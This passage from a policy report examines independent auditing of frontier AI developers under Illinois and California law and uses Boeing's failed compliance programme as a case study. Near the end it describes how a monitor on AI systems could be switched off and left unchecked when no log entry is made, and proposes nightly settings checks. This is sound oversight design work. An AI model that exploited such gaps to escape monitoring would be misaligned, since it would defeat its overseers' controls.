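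AI auditors may not behave as badly, because everyone can read the published report, the lead auditor signs it, and a safety organisation caught hiding a danger could lose its reputation and its donors. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves results. But a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch than a lenient pollution auditor, because "substantial compliance" is a judgement and not a reading that somebody else can take again.

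The small number of clients makes the pressure worse. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A specialist that audited only five developers, for equal fees, would depend on each for 20 per cent of its fees. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but in the United States a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish poor work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, but Illinois has not created one.

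Larkfield can reduce the pressure without waiting for a new law. Its audit committee could appoint the auditor for three annual audits, fix the fees in advance and bar the auditor from other paid work for the company. A second firm could repeat a random sample of the tests. The auditor might still want another contract after three years, so the board should also limit the number of terms.

The state could go further by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering the act, so it has a way to collect the money. Legislators would still have to amend the act, and the state agency would need enough expertise to choose suitable auditors.

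### Too few auditors and no settled standard

The act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Auditors have long-established rules for planning work, gathering evidence and managing conflicts of interest, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of detailed criteria for frontier AI. An auditor can use ordinary methods to confirm that a test took place on a given date, but the field has not agreed on a technical standard for deciding whether the test was good enough to reveal what the model could do.

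AEF-1 is a partial standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, recommends as a baseline. It covers areas such as access, conflicts of interest and the freedom to choose methods. It would help Larkfield write a fair contract, but it does not specify how many failed attempts to break a filter the auditor should consider enough. California's new scheme for verification organisations, with criteria due by May 2027, may provide some of the missing detail, although Illinois does not have to adopt it.

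People qualified to do these audits are also scarce. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If six developers each wanted an audit team of eight at the same time, they would need 48 people, close to the top estimate of METR's entire staff. Some of the best candidates now work inside the companies as embedded assessors or own shares in a former employer.

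Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and letting large professional firms hire specialists as subcontractors. Both would increase the supply of auditors, but an accounting firm that signs work it does not understand would add little. They also propose accrediting auditors and giving limited legal protection to those who follow good practice, because small firms could otherwise avoid the riskiest clients for fear of being sued. Larkfield should start looking for an auditor in the middle of 2027 and ask each candidate to name the people who would do the work.

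## Boeing: how a compliance programme failed under supervision

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody yet knows how well AI developers' compliance programmes hold up over time. Boeing's programme has a longer record. From January 2021 to January 2024, Boeing had to run an anti-fraud programme under an agreement with the US Justice Department, which could prosecute the company if the programme fell short. Boeing had a chief compliance officer, a board committee on safety, reporting channels that employees used, and regular meetings with prosecutors. The Department still found that the programme had failed, mainly because it did not extend far enough into the factories.

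### What Boeing admitted in 2021

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and these made its nose pitch up in an extreme high-speed manoeuvre that airliners perform only in certification tests. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down. In 2015 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS could act only in that manoeuvre. It later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including take-off and landing.

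Boeing told the FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is airworthy about the change, but not the separate FAA group that decides how much new training pilots need. That group required only computer-based training, which takes a few hours, and left MCAS out of the report that airlines base their manuals on. This saved Boeing the cost of simulator training, which it estimated at $243.6 million. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. MCAS had activated on both flights, and all 346 people on board died.

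In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, filed on 7 January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. The Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge if Boeing kept to the agreement for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2,513.6 million, less than a tenth of it as a fine. The fine was $243.6 million, the minimum under the sentencing guidelines, and its calculation includes no credit for a compliance programme. The three points available for an effective programme would have cut that minimum to about $97 million.

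The agreement required Boeing to have a programme to prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". The programme's minimum contents largely follow the elements in the sentencing guidelines, and include a review of policies at least once a year, testing, and root-cause analysis of past misconduct. The Department decided against an independent monitor, partly because it thought the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing instead reported on itself, submitting three written reports over the agreement's term and meeting prosecutors at least every quarter.

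### The door plug and the breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an unused exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries.

Four bolts were missing from the door plug that blew out, according to *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (NTSB, 2025). The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets without creating the required record. Other staff closed it the next day, when none of the specialists responsible for this were at work. Because there was no record, nobody inspected the plug. The NTSB also faulted the FAA for failing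 to make Boeing fix repeated problems with removed parts.

On 14 May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told the court in a letter that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" its compliance programme. Boeing said it believed it had honoured the terms, Quartz reported. The letter does not mention the Alaska Airlines flight (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024). Neither does the longer explanation the Department filed in July, but it describes missing removal records as one of the programme's main weaknesses.

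The agreement let the Department alone decide whether Boeing had breached it, so no court tested the finding. Boeing could reasonably argue that an anti-fraud programme need not cover bolts, since the original fraud concerned statements about pilot training. The Department answered that Boeing certifies to the FAA that each new 737 MAX for an American customer conforms to its approved design, and that the employee who signs relies on the factory's records, so false records make the certificate false. The Department has the better reading, given the words "throughout its operations", though Boeing might have paid more attention to the factories if the agreement had named them.

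### From a guilty plea to a dismissed charge

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) provided for a monitor because Boeing had not shown that its improved controls would prevent similar misconduct. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that he was concerned diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He later wrote that he had also objected to Boeing's power to veto the choice.

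Boeing and the U.S. Department of Justice then signed the *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), dated 29 May 2025, under which the Department would drop the charge.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal, rejected | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal case | Deferred for three years | Guilty plea, three years' probation | Charge dismissed, two-year term |
| Fine | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, less the $243.6 million already paid | Same as the 2024 deal |
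| Airlines | $1,770 million | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Victims' families | $500 million | Amount left to the court | A further $444.5 million |
| Minimum spending on compliance, quality and safety | None | $455 million | $455 million, counted from 24 July 2024 |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) described the 2025 terms as "$1.1 billion in fines", but only $243.6 million of that is a new fine. The total matches the sum of the new fine, the money for the families and the required spending.

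Some of the families opposed the dismissal. They argued, among other things, that the deadline for refiling the charge had passed, so the Department would have little leverage if Boeing broke the new agreement. O'Connor agreed with them that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He doubted that a consultant chosen by Boeing would fix a problem that the Department had said a year earlier required a monitor. The Department replied that the programme had improved and that the FAA was watching the company more closely. O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 because the law did not let him substitute his judgement for that of prosecutors acting in good faith.

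The appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused a rehearing in May (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). Payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin on 1 September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

### The prosecutors' three questions

American prosecutors judge compliance programmes using the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first issued in 2017 and revised several times since. They ask whether a programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. They consider the programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges, so a company can benefit from improving its programme after the offence. The Department did not organise its findings on Boeing around these three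 questions, but the findings fit them well.

A good compliance programme is designed around the company's own risks. Boeing had designed its programme around the last scandal, with new rules and training on how staff communicate with regulators and customers. Between 2021 and 2023, its safety specialists repeatedly found that "out-of-sequence" work, meaning assembly steps that workers have to redo late, could lead Boeing to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. The compliance department took no part in those assessments, so nobody asked whether rushed rework might also produce false records and eventually a false certificate.

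Boeing's compliance programme does not look especially short of money. The $455 million in the plea deal came to about $152 million a year, which the Department described as roughly 75 per cent more than Boeing had planned to spend on compliance in 2024, implying a planned budget of about $87 million. The programme had less power than money. According to the Department, senior executives prioritised moving aircraft through the factories over reducing out-of-sequence work, and its account mentions no compliance officer who stopped the line.

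The clearest failure was in how the programme handled "stamping", which is how mechanics and inspectors confirm that they have completed each step of the build properly. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports that people were breaking the stamping rules. The compliance department responded with training and messages to staff, but did not test enough to find out whether these measures had worked. Around April 2024, Boeing told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina, where the employees involved had not understood the policy.

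Prosecutors made these findings, and Boeing agreed only that they represented the Department's views. The NTSB's separate investigation supports the findings about removal records and the weakness of Boeing's safety management. The Department also acknowledged that Boeing had taken "considerable steps" to improve the programme. Arnold & Porter's *The Boeing DPA Breach* (2024) described the breach finding as a sign that prosecutors had put themselves "squarely in the business of corporate compliance".

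### Do compliance programmes reduce violations?

Boeing's failure is weak evidence about compliance programmes in general. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2022 thirty-year review of its rules for organisations appears to be much stronger evidence against them. Of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992, 11 (about 0.2 per cent) received credit for an effective programme. Nearly nine in ten had no programme.

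The figures cannot show whether programmes work, because they include only organisations that a court sentenced. Suppose 1,000 companies have good programmes and 1,000 have none, and 50 of those without one offend and are convicted. If the programmes work, perhaps only 10 of the companies with one offend, and prosecutors let 8 of them off because of their programmes. If the programmes are useless, 50 offend and prosecutors let off 48. In both cases, the court records show 2 convicted companies with a programme and 50 without. Boeing is missing from the data for this case because the court never convicted it.

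Critics think the second possibility is closer to the truth. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that programmes may do little to deter misconduct while making companies look respectable and reducing their liability. A code of conduct and a training course are cheap to produce, and a court will struggle to tell whether a programme is sincere. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) found that ethics programmes at large American companies were not associated with fewer violations of workplace safety law.

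The Boeing case partly supports the critics. In 2021 the Department cited improvements to Boeing's programme as one reason not to impose a monitor, before three years of operation had shown whether they worked. In 2025 it cited further improvements when it accepted a consultant. But the programme did not earn Boeing a lower fine, and between those two decisions the Department looked beyond the programme's documents and found it inadequate.

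Other research finds that compliance programmes have effects under particular conditions. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if the plants had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Parker and Nielsen (2009) surveyed 999 large Australian businesses and found that formal systems made some difference to how companies managed compliance, but managers' values and oversight mattered too.

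These studies are observational, so they are weaker evidence than the randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat. But Boeing fits two of the conditions that Short and Toffel associate with failure. It made its promises under threat of prosecution, and it already had a criminal conviction from 1989, a non-prosecution agreement from 2006 and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality. This evidence suggests that a compliance programme is worth having when outsiders inspect the work, but is a poor substitute for that inspection.

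### What carries over to AI developers

Boeing's separation of compliance from engineering is the problem that applies most directly to frontier AI developers. A transparency report depends on test logs, just as Boeing's certificate depended on stamps. If compliance staff see only the finished report, they cannot know that a team skipped a test or ran it on the wrong model version. They need to attend the technical risk assessments, which Boeing's compliance staff did not do.

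AI developers could also easily repeat the door-plug failure, in which a missing record meant that nobody did an inspection. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield switches off a monitor to repair a server. Larkfield requires the engineer to log the change, and the log entry prompts a colleague to check later that the monitor is back on. If the engineer forgets the entry, nobody checks. An automatic nightly comparison of the actual settings with the approved ones would catch the problem even without the entry.

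Regular reports are weak protection too, because an official who reads a company's description of its own controls will rarely discover that workers ignore them. Boeing met prosecutors at least every three months, which is also California's default interval for AI developers to submit summaries of risk from internal use of their models.

Other features of the case do not apply to AI. An aircraft has an approved design, written assembly steps and a known number of bolts, so an inspector can tell that four are missing. AI developers have no agreed design for a safe model, and OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy. An AI developer could keep perfect records of a test that measures the wrong thing, and better compliance staff would not solve that problem.

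Boeing also had an established regulator, the FAA, which could ground its aircraft and did so in the United States from 13 March 2019. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power, and the European AI Office's enforcement powers are only months old. The FAA's oversight of Boeing's removal records was ineffective despite the agency's decades of experience, so a new regulator with few technical staff may well do worse.

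After the door plug came off, the NTSB, a public body independent of both Boeing and the FAA, investigated and published what each had done wrong. No American agency has that role for AI. OpenAI itself commissioned the independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and a company that didn't want to know what had happened could choose not to commission one.
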